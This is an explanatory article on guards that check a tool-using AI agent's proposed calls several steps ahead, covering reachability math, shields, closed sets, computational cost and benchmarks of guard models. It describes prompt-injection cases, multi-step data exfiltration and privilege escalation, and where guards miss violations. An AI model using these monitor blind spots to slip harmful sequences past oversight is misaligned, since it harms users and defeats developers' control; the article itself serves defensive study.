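# Checking agent actions several steps ahead: bounded-horizon safety, its cost and its approximations

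## What does it mean to check an action several steps ahead?

An AI agent here means a language model that a developer has connected to software tools. A user gives it a task in ordinary language, and the model proposes a tool call, such as opening a file, sending a message or changing a setting. The surrounding software executes the call and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next call, and the loop repeats. Some calls have effects that nobody can reverse, so developers often place another piece of software, called a guard or guardrail, between the agent and its tools. It inspects every proposed call before execution and permits it, blocks it or returns it to the agent for revision. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, call it a shield.

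A guard can check only the direct result of a proposed action, meaning whether the call itself breaks a rule. It can also compute whether the call opens a path to a violation within a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, H. This computation is a bounded-horizon reachability check. Checking only the direct result, also called a next-state check, is the special case H = 1. *DreamGuard* (2026), which describes a forward-looking guard, draws a similar distinction between immediate risks, where the action is hazardous at the current step, and long-horizon risks, where an action looks harmless in isolation but contributes to a hazardous outcome over the whole run.

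### The loop and the guard's place in it

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) presents the loop as an algorithm. The agent proposes an action in its current context. A feedback source assesses the action against a set of policies, and a decision rule uses the assessment to permit or refuse it. If the rule permits the action, the software executes it, records the result, and restarts the loop with the updated context. If the rule refuses the action, the agent receives the rejected action along with the feedback and proposes another, until a budget of checks runs out. The algorithm also needs a prearranged outcome for the pending action in case the assessment fails, for example because the guard cannot reach its predictor.

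The possible verdicts vary between systems. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) defines a gate that decides, before an action takes irreversible effect, whether to allow it, block it or substitute a different action. DreamGuard's verdicts are PASS, HOLD and BLOCK, where HOLD interrupts execution because the evidence is weak or risk has built up over the run. The risk values below depend on whether a guard can substitute actions or only refuse them.

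### States, actions and the unsafe set

To look ahead, a guard needs a model of what can happen, usually a Markov decision process. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, define this as a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, and a probability distribution over next states for each pair of state and action. At each step, the agent chooses an action, and the next state is drawn at random from the corresponding distribution. The definition doesn't specify how the agent chooses, which is useful when the agent is a language model whose workings nobody can write down.

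The state has to contain everything about the agent, its tools and its environment that affects what can happen next. In Ray's example of a payments assistant, one rule caps the total that the assistant may transfer to any one recipient in a day. A guard that checks only the proposed transfer cannot apply this rule, so the state must include the running total for each recipient. If the state is complete in this way, the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action, which is the Markov assumption. The transition model is the table of these distributions for each state and action.

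The unsafe set consists of the states that count as a violation. In the model, the harm is done once the system enters one of these states, and no later action leads out of the set. People decide which states belong in the set, but recognising them at run time can be hard. For example, another of Ray's rules forbids mailing personal data to unapproved recipients, and checking whether a text contains personal data requires a classifier, which can make mistakes.

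The horizon H counts executed steps, starting with the action being checked as step 1. A blocked proposal changes nothing in the environment and does not advance the count. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026), which applies this kind of model to tool-using agents, uses the same convention.

### Where the idea comes from

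The method is several decades older than language models. In the late 1970s engineers began to examine communication protocols by listing every combined state that two communicating machines and the messages in transit between them could reach, and searching the list for deadlocks and for messages that a machine had no instruction to receive. Model checking generalized these searches. In their *Turing Lecture*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis date its founding papers to 1981 and describe it as an algorithm that determines whether an abstract model satisfies a formal specification and, if it does not, returns an execution that shows the fault. Clarke notes in *Model Checking* that the system has to be finite or have a finite abstraction; hardware and communication protocols were early successes. A later variant, bounded model checking, unrolls the system for a fixed number of steps and checks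 whether a violation can occur within them, which is the question a guard with a horizon has to answer. Probabilistic model checkers added probabilities to the search.

Robotics researchers reached the same idea through work on control. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes earlier work on autonomous driving, in which a system computes all states from which a collision can follow and restricts the car's controls accordingly. The paper contrasts this with guardrails for language models, many of which assess risk one generation step at a time.

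The agent case differs mostly in its setting. A protocol designer runs the analysis once, before deployment, on their own specification, but a guard has to run it, or look up its result, at every tool call, for an environment that nobody fully specified.

### A mail assistant and a forwarding rule

A small example shows how the definitions work together. A mail assistant has read a message from an unknown sender and now proposes a rule that forwards incoming mail to an outside address. The proposal may result from a prompt injection, meaning instructions that somebody planted in the message and that the agent follows as if they came from its user. While the rule is active, private mail arrives and leaks with probability 0.2 per step, whatever the agent does. The agent can remove the rule, but the removal takes effect only at the end of the step, so mail can still leak during that step. Three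 states are enough to model this example.

| State | Action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Read mail, or halt | No rule |
| No rule | Create the rule | Rule active |
| Rule active | Remove the rule | Leaked with probability 0.2, otherwise no rule |
| Rule active | Anything else, including halting | Leaked with probability 0.2, otherwise rule still active |
| Leaked | Anything | Leaked |

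The unsafe set contains only the state "leaked". An active forwarding rule is not itself a violation, since people set up such rules for good reasons.

Baheri and Wei assume that halting is always a safe stop, meaning that no violation can follow it. That is reasonable in many environments, but in the mail example it holds only while no forwarding rule exists. Once a rule is active, the mail server keeps forwarding messages after the agent has stopped.

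### Computing the risk backwards

The probability of reaching the unsafe set within a given number of steps follows from a recursion that starts at the end. Let V(k, s) be the probability of entering the unsafe set within k further steps from state s, and let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Then:

- V(0, s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and 0 otherwise.
- V(k, s) = 1 if s is unsafe.
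- For every other s and k ≥ 1, V(k, s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(k − 1, s′), where the sum runs over all next states s′ and a is the action taken in s.

The risk of a proposed action uses up one step and hands the rest to V:

Risk(H, s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(H − 1, s′)

Suppose the agent creates the rule and then leaves it alone. With no steps remaining, the state "rule active" has value 0, because nothing has leaked yet. With one step remaining, its value is 0.2. With two, it is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, because the mail either leaks on the first step or still faces the one-step risk on the second. Three steps give 0.488 and four give 0.5904. The direct formula 1 − 0.8^4, which is one minus the chance of no leak in four steps, also gives 0.5904.

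Creating the rule takes one step and always leads to "rule active". Its risk is therefore 0 at H = 1, 0.20 at H = 2 and 0.59 at H = 5. A check of only the next state gives the action zero risk, even though it will more likely than not leak private mail within five steps if left uncorrected.

### Worst, expected and best continuation

The figure of 0.59 depends on the assumption that the agent never removes the rule. The recursion needs an action at every later step, but the agent has not chosen those actions yet. What counts as "reachable" therefore depends on an unstated choice about how to fill them in.

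One option is to assume that the agent takes the action with the highest risk at each state, which puts a maximum over actions in front of the sum in the recursion. Baheri and Wei use this form and show that no controller has a higher risk than the resulting value, even one that chooses at random or uses the whole transcript, because an average of several risks never exceeds the largest of them. The bound therefore covers an agent that follows an attacker's instructions, and it still holds if the language model is replaced by another. For the forwarding rule, the worst continuation is to leave the rule in place, which gives a risk of 0.59 at H = 5.

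A second option is to assume typical behaviour. If the guard has a description of how the agent chooses, it can treat the choices as probabilities, and the recursion averages over them. Suppose the agent removes an active rule with probability 0.1 per step and never adds it again. A state with the rule active and k steps remaining then has the value 0.2 + 0.72 × (the value with k − 1 steps remaining), where 0.72 is the probability that no mail leaks in the current step (0.8) and the agent leaves the rule in place (0.9). Four rounds of the recursion give about 0.52. The accuracy of this result depends on the description of the agent. At a removal rate of 0.5 the same calculation gives 0.32, but an agent that removes the rule at that rate in ordinary runs may never remove it after a prompt injection.

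The third option is to assume the best continuation that the guard could still bring about, taking a minimum over actions instead of the maximum. After the rule is created, the best continuation is to remove it in the next step. That leaves one exposed step, so the risk is 0.20 however long the horizon is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) uses this approach, valuing each action by the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy can achieve from the state after the action.

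The table gives the risk of creating the rule under all three assumptions, but the risk of reading another message instead under only the two extreme ones. Calculating an expected value for reading would also require knowing how often the agent later creates the rule.

| H | Create rule: worst | Create rule: expected | Create rule: best | Read mail: worst | Read mail: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
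| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0 |

Reading mail does no harm, but the column for reading under the worst continuation shows a risk of 0.49 at H = 5. This is because an agent that reads a message at step 1 can create the rule at step 2 and leave it active for the remaining three steps. A guard that blocked every action with a worst-case risk above 0.05 would forbid the assistant to read mail and, for the same reason, to do almost anything else that leaves it free to act afterwards.

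Under the best continuation, reading mail carries a risk of 0, because the guard can still refuse the rule when the agent proposes it. Once the rule exists, no course of action brings the risk below 0.20. A limit of 0.05 on the best-continuation risk therefore permits reading mail and blocks creating the rule. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a condition of this form. Its shield permits an action if some policy after it keeps the next h steps safe with probability at least 1 − θ, so the limit of 0.05 corresponds to θ = 0.05.

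Baheri and Wei avoid the difficulty in another way, by taking the maximum only over the actions that the guard permits in each state, rather than over everything the agent might propose. If the guard forbids "create the rule" in the state without a rule, the worst-case risk of reading mail falls from 0.49 to 0. Assuming the worst continuation is therefore sensible when certifying a finished guard, because its refusals already limit what can follow. The assumption works badly for testing single actions when nothing blocks the later ones.

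### What the guard can enforce

The best-continuation value depends on what the guard can do. If the guard can substitute actions, it can carry out the removal itself, and 0.20 is the correct figure for the rule. If it can only refuse or halt, it can block everything except the removal, but it can't make the agent propose the removal. If the agent never does, the server keeps forwarding and the risk over five steps is 0.59 again. For reading mail, either kind of guard can keep the risk at 0, because refusing is enough.

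A guard also cannot control the environment, so the minimum risk should be taken only over the agent's actions, and anything engineers do not know about the rest of the system should count against the proposed action. The adaptive shield does this for models whose transition probabilities are known only as ranges. It calculates risk using the best policy and the least favourable probabilities. If the leak rate in the mail example were somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3 per step, the best-continuation risk of the rule would count as 0.30.

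A fixed limit also needs an exception for states that are already dangerous. Suppose the rule is active because an earlier check missed it. Removing it now carries a risk of 0.20. Doing something else first and removing it one step later carries a risk of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. Both exceed the limit of 0.05, so a guard that applied it strictly would block the one action that helps. The adaptive shield therefore has a second rule: if no action is safe enough, it permits only those close to the safest one available. Jansen and colleagues use a relative limit throughout. Their shield permits an action if its risk, multiplied by a factor δ between 0 and 1, does not exceed the risk of the safest action. In the example, the guard would permit only immediate removal with δ = 0.9, but with δ = 0.5 it would also permit a delay, since half of 0.36 is less than 0.20. It would then permit the same delay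 again at the next step.

### Possible at all, or more likely than a limit

The values so far are probabilities, but a guard can instead compute only whether a violation is possible, by searching a graph backward from the unsafe set. For each step of lookahead, the search adds every state from which some action can lead into the current set. In the mail example, the first step adds "rule active" and the second adds "no rule", after which the set contains every state. Forejt and colleagues point out that this analysis requires knowing only which transitions can occur, not how probable they are. For tool calls, the possible transitions are often easier to know, because an engineer can usually list what a call may return long before anybody has measured how often it returns each result.

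The choice of continuation matters here too. After the agent reads mail, some continuations can lead to a leak and others exclude it. After it creates the forwarding rule, a leak is possible under every continuation. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) states that classical shields block any action that leads to a bad state with positive probability, however small. In the forwarding-rule example, such a shield reaches the same verdicts as the limit of 0.05. It permits reading mail, because the guard can still rule out a leak, and blocks creating the rule.

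The verdicts differ when the environment contains risk that nobody can remove. Suppose the mail server misdelivers a private message with probability 0.001 at every step, whatever the assistant does. A shield that demands certainty then rejects every action, including halting. Over five steps the unavoidable risk is about 0.005, a tenth of the limit, so a guard that compares probabilities still permits the assistant to read mail. One reason Jansen and colleagues give for probabilistic shields is that policies satisfying an absolute restriction may not exist.

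*The P operator*, a page in the manual for the widely used probabilistic model checker PRISM, describes notation that makes these distinctions explicit. The operator X refers only to the next state, while F<=5 means "at some point within five steps". Pmin and Pmax give the lowest and highest probability over all policies. A property with a bound, such as P<=0.05 [ F<=5 "leak" ], is true only if every policy meets the bound, so it tests the worst continuation by default. In the mail example, this property is false before the agent has done anything, because one policy creates the rule immediately.

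A shield that never permits a step into danger keeps the whole run safe, but a shield that only limits the risk of each step does not limit the total risk. Suppose that sending a message to an unchecked mailing list leaks with probability 0.04 and leaves no lasting danger behind. Each message passes a limit of 0.05, but the probability that at least one of five messages leaks is 1 − 0.96^5, or about 0.18. Heck and colleagues make the same objection to the relative shields that Jansen and colleagues introduced. They find that these shields guarantee no bound on the overall risk.

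The obvious remedy is to track the risk already taken, but Heck and colleagues prove that no guard can both guarantee a limit on the total risk and leave alone every agent that stays within it. In their example, chance sends the agent to one of two states, each of which offers a harmless action and a ruinous one, and the permitted probability of ruin for the whole run is 0.5. An agent that would choose the ruinous action in only one of the states is within the limit, but a guard that observes the agent in one state cannot know what it would have done in the other. If the guard permits the ruinous action in both states, an agent that takes it in both is certain to be ruined. If the guard blocks it in either state, it interferes with some agents that were within the limit.

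The guard also needs an assumption about the branches it does not examine. The pessimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes the worst policy in those branches and loosens its restrictions only after the agent has taken enough safe actions. Their optimistic shield assumes the best policy, adds up the agent's departures from it, and permits only the safest actions once the total exceeds a set limit. In their experiments, the pessimistic shield permitted the same actions as a classical shield, while the optimistic one blocked only a few actions, all clearly dangerous.

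## Why does checking only the next state miss some violations?

When the mail assistant proposes its forwarding rule, a guard that checks only the next state finds nothing wrong, because no mail has leaked yet. It is tempting to describe this as harmless steps adding up to harm, but three different failures fit that description:

- Forgotten history: the guard keeps no record of earlier calls, so it does not recognise the call that completes a harmful sequence.
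- Harm in motion: the guard permits an action after which the environment can cause a violation without any further call from the agent.
- A late block: the guard stops the harmful call, but only after the agent has taken steps that it cannot undo, which leaves the user's task stuck halfway.

When a check misses a violation because it ignores earlier calls, keeping a record of those calls fixes the problem without lookahead. Blocking an action too late doesn't break a safety rule, so the fix has to address the task instead. Lookahead is strictly necessary only when an action sets later harm in motion, and even then a rule can replace it if whoever wrote the rule has already looked ahead.

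Suppose an assistant shares an empty folder through a public link. If only the assistant can add files, a guard that has recorded the link can wait and block the call if the assistant later tries to add a confidential file. If colleagues also use the folder, one of them may add a confidential file next week, and there will be no tool call for the guard to block.

### Calls that are harmless one by one

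*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case of forgotten history: an agent reads a sensitive file and then sends its contents to an external location. Each step may seem reasonable on its own. *STAC* (2025) found that attackers can often get agents to carry out harmful operations by chaining tool calls that each look harmless. The decisive evidence may also be missing from the agent's final answer. *TRACE* (2026) notes that an intermediate step, such as a change of permissions or a hidden transfer of data, can determine the risk of a run even when the final reply looks harmless.

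In all these cases the guard's state is incomplete. Once the guard in Ray's payments example keeps a running total for each recipient, it can block the transfer that would exceed the daily cap, even with a horizon of 1.

The same repair works for every rule whose violation can be detected from the sequence of calls up to and including the current one. An engineer adds the facts the rule depends on to the state, so that the call completing the forbidden sequence leads directly into the unsafe set. For the sensitive file, the state only needs to record whether the agent has read it. Once it has, the guard blocks messages to outside addresses.

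The guard with a record also restricts the agent less than some forms of lookahead. It lets the agent read the file and use it for internal work. A reachability check that assumes the worst continuation would block the agent from reading the file, because the agent could message an outsider after reading it.

### Agent-C and rules about order

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a guard that enforces rules about the order of calls. Developers write the rules in a small formal language with operators such as Before and After. Under one rule, a shop's customer service agent may fetch the details of an order only if it has already looked up the customer by email, the lookup succeeded, and the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C checks the first two conditions against its record of the run. It checks the third by querying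 the shop's database, because the earlier calls may not show who owns the order.

The record, or trace, lists every call with its inputs, its output and the relevant database values at that time. When the agent proposes a call, Agent-C appends it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, then searches for any continuation of the trace that satisfies the rules. If one exists, the call passes. Otherwise the model must generate a different call, and after a fixed number of failed attempts Agent-C adds an error message to the model's context.

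Agent-C therefore considers the future, but only the agent's own calls, and it assumes the agent will make the most favourable ones. This makes no difference for a Before rule, because no later call can repair a trace in which the agent fetched the order first. Under an After rule, such as "close every file after opening it", Agent-C lets the agent open a file because closing it later would satisfy the rule. If the agent tries to finish with the file still open, Agent-C records an error ending, but it cannot make the agent close the file. Kamath and colleagues' theorem about complete runs covers only runs without an error ending.

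The Agent-C paper tests its guard on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations in which another language model plays the customer. The benchmark has 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. The paper adds 17 adversarial tasks to each setting, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 93% of the ordinary shop tasks but in only 4 of the 17 adversarial ones, and it carried out the forbidden request in 5. With Agent-C, all five models tested followed the policy every time.

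That perfect score largely follows from the design, since Agent-C refuses any call that breaks the encoded policy, so the comparison with other guards is more informative. DynaGuard, a language model that reads the policy in English and judges each call, raised the conformance of the open model Qwen3-32B on ordinary shop tasks from 38% to 77%, but the share of tasks the agent completed within the policy fell from 26% to 10%. With Agent-C, that share rose to 53%. In one test with DynaGuard, the agent disclosed an order's details to a customer who had not yet identified herself.

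The result applies to policies that can be written as exact conditions on calls and database values. A language model may be able to help write these conditions. In a single test on the ordinary shop tasks, rules that Claude Sonnet 4.5 derived from the English policy performed as well as the handwritten ones. For agents with fixed workflows, *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) also bases a guard on the sequence of calls, using anomaly detection adapted from sequence-based intrusion detection.

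### How much a record improves detection

NEXUS provides the clearest measurement of what a guard loses without a record. This monitor inspects a plan of one or more tool calls before execution. It applies nine fixed rules, scans the arguments for items such as passwords and suspicious addresses, and computes a risk score. It then allows the plan, blocks it, asks the user to confirm it, or returns it for revision.

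The NEXUS monitor reached an F1 score of 0.949 on 128 test plans that Hossain and colleagues generated from templates. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe plans that the monitor catches, and a perfect score is 1. NEXUS scored only 0.500 on the "multi-step escalation" category, which Hossain and colleagues attribute to the monitor judging each turn independently.

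The figure rests on few examples, since nine categories share the 128 plans. The reported data set sizes are also inconsistent. The training, validation and test sets have 300, 63 and 128 plans, which makes 491, but the benchmark has only 428. Some test plans may therefore have been used in training too. Such overlap would matter less for the F1 scores, because adding the trained risk score to the fixed rules changed none of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts on this test.

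Hossain and colleagues then gave the monitor a memory of the sensitive items exposed so far in the session, the permissions accumulated, the number of repeated unsafe attempts and the total cost. They wrote 120 test sessions, of which 25 are legitimate and 95 contain an attack that unfolds over several turns, for example by moving data out in stages or gradually acquiring privileges. The monitor caught none of the 95 critical turns without the memory. With it, the monitor caught all 95 and stopped none of the legitimate sessions.

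The jump supports the diagnosis that the monitor lacked state, since nothing else about the monitor changed and it still did not look ahead. But the result is a poor estimate of performance in deployment. The same team wrote the sessions and chose what the memory records, and the two match closely. For example, the memory counts repeated unsafe attempts, and 20 of the sessions consist of such attempts. Hossain and colleagues state that they have not validated the extension on traces from real use. With only 25 legitimate sessions, the result is also compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 14%.

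A longer record of calls does not help when the calls don't distinguish harmful work from ordinary work. NEXUS scored 0.591 on AgentHarm, a public benchmark that pairs harmful requests with benign ones that use the same tools. The difference is in the user's request, which NEXUS does not read.

### Prompt injection over several steps

Many guards are language models that read the history of a run and judge the next call, so in principle they have the record they need. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested how well such models use that record. One part of their benchmark has 1,220 single steps from AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection, and 352 of them are unsafe. Each step comes with the history before it.

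Two widely used guard models trained to moderate text missed most of the unsafe steps. Llama Guard 3 caught 22% and Qwen3Guard under 2%. GPT-4o caught all the unsafe steps but raised so many false alarms that it judged only 56% of all steps correctly. Mou and colleagues trained their own guard to check, before rating a proposed call, whether the user's request is harmful and whether the call is connected to an attack in the history. This guard caught 89% of the unsafe steps and judged 92% of all steps correctly, although its training data contained no runs from AgentDojo.

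*StepGuard* (2026) reports a similar pattern on the same benchmark and adds three collections of whole runs. The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Guard model | Steps with harmful requests | Steps with prompt injection | Whole runs (mean of three benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.4 | 90.3 | 84.4 |
| ProGuard | 82.4 | 9.6 | 33.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.3 | 26.1 | 15.7 |
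| Qwen3Guard | 77.3 | 0.0 | 19.1 |

The specialised guards match or outperform GPT-5.4 when the user openly asks for something harmful. They fail when the user's request is harmless and the attack is in an earlier tool result. A guard can detect such an attack only by connecting the proposed call to that result.

Scores for whole runs don't show whether a guard can stop a harmful run in time. *ATBench* (2026), one of the three collections, gives each completed run a single verdict and does not mark the step at which it became unsafe. A model can therefore score well even if it recognises harmful runs only after they have finished.

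Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceSafe*, come closer to the situation a guard actually faces. They collected successful runs of five models on a public tool-use benchmark, used a program to insert one fault into each run, and cut the run off at that point. The faults fall into 12 categories, including planted instructions, leaked access keys, calls to tools that do not exist and misleading tool descriptions. Chen and colleagues tested 13 general-purpose language models and 7 specialised guards on the resulting benchmark of more than 1,000 runs.

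When the models only had to label runs safe or unsafe, the best scored 63%, averaged over harmful and harmless runs, compared with 50% for guessing. The specialised guards tended to miss faults: one based on Llama caught 19% of them while accepting 98% of the harmless runs. General-purpose models tended to flag harmless runs instead, and one small model flagged all of them. Results improved when the models had to choose between "harmless" and four named types of risk, with Qwen3-14B reaching 84%.

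Across models, the scores correlated strongly (about 0.8) with results on a test of handling structured data, but hardly at all (0.05) with resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Chen and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is reading the dense, nested format of tool calls.

Detection on the benchmark was also better in runs of 15 or more steps than in runs of 5. But each unsafe run contains a single fault, so the benchmark tests whether a guard can find one bad step in its context, not whether it can follow a long chain of harmless-looking calls. Even the leaks, where the sensitive value comes from an earlier step, end with a call that looks wrong by itself, such as one that passes an access key to a weather service.

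### A block that comes too late for the task

Suppose an airline agent cancels a passenger's booking and then tries to book a replacement that the policy forbids. The guard blocks the second call, so the passenger has no seat even though the agent has broken no rule. A longer safety horizon would not reveal the problem, because every state along the way is safe.

Before the cancellation, the guard would have had to check whether permitted calls could still complete the task, which is a reachability check for the goal instead of the unsafe set. Explaining a refusal to the agent can also help, although it can't restore a cancelled booking. Mou and colleagues report that such feedback raised task completion under prompt injection by roughly 10%.

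### Harm that needs no further call

All the attacks above end with a call that the guard could refuse. The NEXUS sessions and the TraceSafe runs don't measure harm in motion, because both end with something the agent proposes. In the mail example, the agent's last call creates the forwarding rule, and the mail server then causes the leak. Even if the guard has a perfect record that includes the rule, it has no call to block when the mail goes out.

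Agent-C would have this problem if a developer required only that the agent remove every forwarding rule after creating it. Agent-C would let the agent create a rule, because removing it later would satisfy the requirement. The trace lists only the agent's calls, so it would not show any mail that leaked before the rule was removed.

Kamath and colleagues exclude such cases by explicitly assuming that no other process changes the state of the tools. Their safety proof also relies on the assumption that doing nothing is harmless. When the model fails to produce a permitted call, Agent-C substitutes one that does nothing, and the trace still satisfies the rules. This is reasonable for a simulated shop where only the agent edits orders, but in the mail example, the mail leaks if the agent does nothing.

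The developer can solve the problem with a wider rule that forbids any forwarding rule with an outside address, which Agent-C can enforce by checking one argument of the call. The guard again checks only the next state, but the developer has had to look ahead in its place, working out what an active forwarding rule leads to and choosing the last point at which a refusal still helps.

### When the next state is enough

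The definitions in the previous section give an exact condition for when a next-state check is enough. A set of states that contains no unsafe states is closed if, from every state in it, at least one permitted action keeps the system in the set, whatever the environment does. A guard that protects a closed set permits an action only if every state it could lead to next is in the set.

Such a guard needs no further lookahead. If the system starts inside the set, some action keeps it there, and the guard permits only actions that do. The next state is therefore also in the set, and the same argument applies at every later step. A guard that can only refuse actions needs a slightly stronger condition. Doing nothing must also keep the system inside the set, because the agent may never propose another action that does.

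An ordinary next-state check protects all states outside the unsafe set, which in the mail example are "no rule" and "rule active". These two states do not form a closed set, because mail can leak from "rule active" under every action, including removing the rule. The state "no rule" is a closed set by itself, since reading mail and halting both preserve it. A next-state check that protects only "no rule" blocks the assistant from creating the rule and permits every other action.

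For larger models, a program can find the closed set by repeated removal:

- C₀ contains every state outside the unsafe set.
- Cₖ₊₁ contains the states in Cₖ from which some action leads only to states in Cₖ.

The procedure stops when a round removes nothing. In a finite model this happens after at most as many rounds as there are states, and the result is the largest closed set. Each round adds one step of lookahead. Cₖ contains the states from which the agent can avoid a violation with certainty for k more steps. The final set contains the states from which it can do so forever, so computing this set is equivalent to looking ahead without a limit.

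A check with horizon H permits an action if all its possible next states lie in the set with index H − 1. In the mail example, C₀ contains "no rule" and "rule active". C₁ and every later set contain only "no rule", so a horizon of 2 permits the same actions as any longer one.

A guard needs a longer horizon when the harm takes longer to arrive. Suppose the mail server activates a new rule two steps after its creation, and the agent can't cancel it. If the agent creates the rule in step 1, it becomes active in step 3 and mail can leak in step 4. The first round of removal eliminates "rule active", and the next two rounds eliminate the two waiting states. A guard with a horizon of 4 blocks the creation, but one with a horizon of 3 permits it and detects only one step later that every available action is dangerous. A guard that has stored the final set needs to check only the next state, as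 long as the model remains correct. If an engineer adds a tool or the server's behaviour changes, the set may no longer be closed.

Some environments have no closed set. If the mail server can misdeliver a private message at any step, as in the earlier variant of the example, the first round removes every state, so the guard has to compare probabilities with a limit instead.

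## What does an exact check cost?

The mail assistant has three states and a few actions, so a guard can compute its risk at any practical horizon almost instantly. A working agent may have dozens of tools, and the number of possible futures multiplies with every step of lookahead. An exact check accounts for all the futures the model allows. It can follow every path, work backwards over states, or give a logical formula to a solver, and each method becomes computationally demanding for a different reason.

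### Enumerating every path

The most direct procedure follows every path to the end of the horizon and records whether it enters the unsafe set. Suppose an agent can choose among 10 tool calls at each step, and each call can have 3 outcomes. Each step then has 30 branches, which gives 30^5 = 24.3 million paths at H = 5. Doubling the horizon squares the number of paths, so there are about 5.9 × 10^14 at H = 10.

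Whether 24.3 million paths are too many depends on how long it takes to follow each one. A program that simulates a million paths per second finishes in 24 seconds at H = 5 but needs almost 19 years at H = 10. If the guard has to run real software in an isolated copy of the environment, or use a language model to predict what each tool would return, even one second per path is optimistic. At that speed, H = 5 takes 281 days. Since the agent has already proposed its first action, step 1 has only 3 branches, which reduces the check to 2.43 million paths and 28 days.

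A guard that only checks whether a violation is possible can stop at the first one it finds. It has to follow every path to show that none leads to a violation, so harmless actions take the longest to check.

However, enumeration needs little memory, because the guard can follow one path at a time. It also needs no description of the state, only a way to try an action and then undo it.

### Working backwards over states

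The recursion in the first section avoids most of this work because many paths lead to the same state. In the mail example, an assistant that reads messages A and B in either order ends up in "no rule". With three steps remaining, the risk is V(3, no rule) either way, and the recursion computes it once. Merging the paths doesn't change the result as long as the state is complete. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018) notes that for finite-horizon problems of this kind, it is enough to consider policies that depend only on the current state and the number of steps taken.

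The number of operations in an exact check is the number of states times the number of branches per state times the number of steps. Suppose 20 true-or-false facts describe the state, such as whether a forwarding rule exists or whether the agent has read a confidential file. There are then 2^20 states, or about a million. With 30 branches per state and a horizon of H = 10 steps, the recursion takes about 3 × 10^8 operations, which an ordinary computer can perform in seconds. Raising H to 20 only doubles the number of operations.

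The number of facts matters far more, because each added fact doubles the number of states. With 40 facts, the recursion takes about 3 × 10^14 operations, about half the number of paths at H = 10, and storing one 8-byte number for each state takes almost 9 terabytes. An agent that manages 40 files needs 40 facts just to record which files are public.

A guard can also combine the two procedures. It searches forward from the current state, merges paths that meet, and then runs the recursion only over the states it found. The search visits no state more than once per step and ignores states the agent cannot reach within the horizon. How much this saves depends on how often paths meet.

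### One formula for the whole horizon

Bounded model checking does not visit states one by one. It describes all H steps in a single logical formula, with a separate copy of the state for each step, and asks a solver whether any combination of values makes the formula true:

Start(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, a₁, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(s_{H−1}, a_H, s_H) ∧ (Unsafe(s₁) ∨ … ∨ Unsafe(s_H))

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". Start describes the current state. Step is true if the action can lead from the first state to the second, and Unsafe is true of the states in the unsafe set. If the solver finds suitable values, they give a sequence of actions and outcomes that ends in a violation. If it proves that none exist, no violation is reachable within H steps.

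*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) shows how to write the Step part for tool calls. MANTRA converts written manuals into tests of whether agents follow the procedures. Its solver runs before any agent does, so it is not a guard. In one example, an agent handles a company's hardware requests. The tool that assigns a warehouse worker to fetch an item requires the item to be in stock. The tool that creates a purchase order requires the item to be out of stock and the agent to have first consulted an older ordering portal.

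For every step up to the bound, the MANTRA compiler creates a variable for the tool that the agent calls, variables for the tool's arguments, and copies of all facts before and after the call. It then adds three conditions for each tool and step:

- If the step calls this tool, the tool's preconditions hold before the step.
- If the step calls this tool, the tool's postconditions hold after the step.
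- If the step calls this tool, every fact that the postconditions do not mention keeps its value.

The last condition, known as the frame axiom, is easy to forget. Without it, the solver could let an item come into stock during an unrelated call and report a sequence that could never happen. The compiler also adds an action that changes nothing, so the formula covers runs shorter than the bound.

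The formula stays small. With 20 facts and H = 10, it contains 11 copies of each fact, or 220 true-or-false variables, plus the variables for calls and arguments. A 21st fact adds 11 variables to the formula, whereas it would double the table for the recursion. A small formula can still take a long time to solve, because in the worst case a solver's running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Solvers are fast when the rules let them discard large groups of combinations at once.

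Anand and colleagues use the solver to compare two formal versions of the same passage, both written by a language model. One version is a set of tool rules like those above, and the other is a list of checks that an agent's run must pass. In the hardware example, an early list required the agent to check the inventory and assign a worker, but did not specify the order. The solver found a run that assigned the worker first, which passed the checks but violated a precondition in the tool rules. MANTRA then added the missing condition. Of 703 generated test cases, 285 passed this comparison and a final manual inspection. The low yield matters to anyone building a guard this way, because a solver's answer is exact only for the rules it receives.

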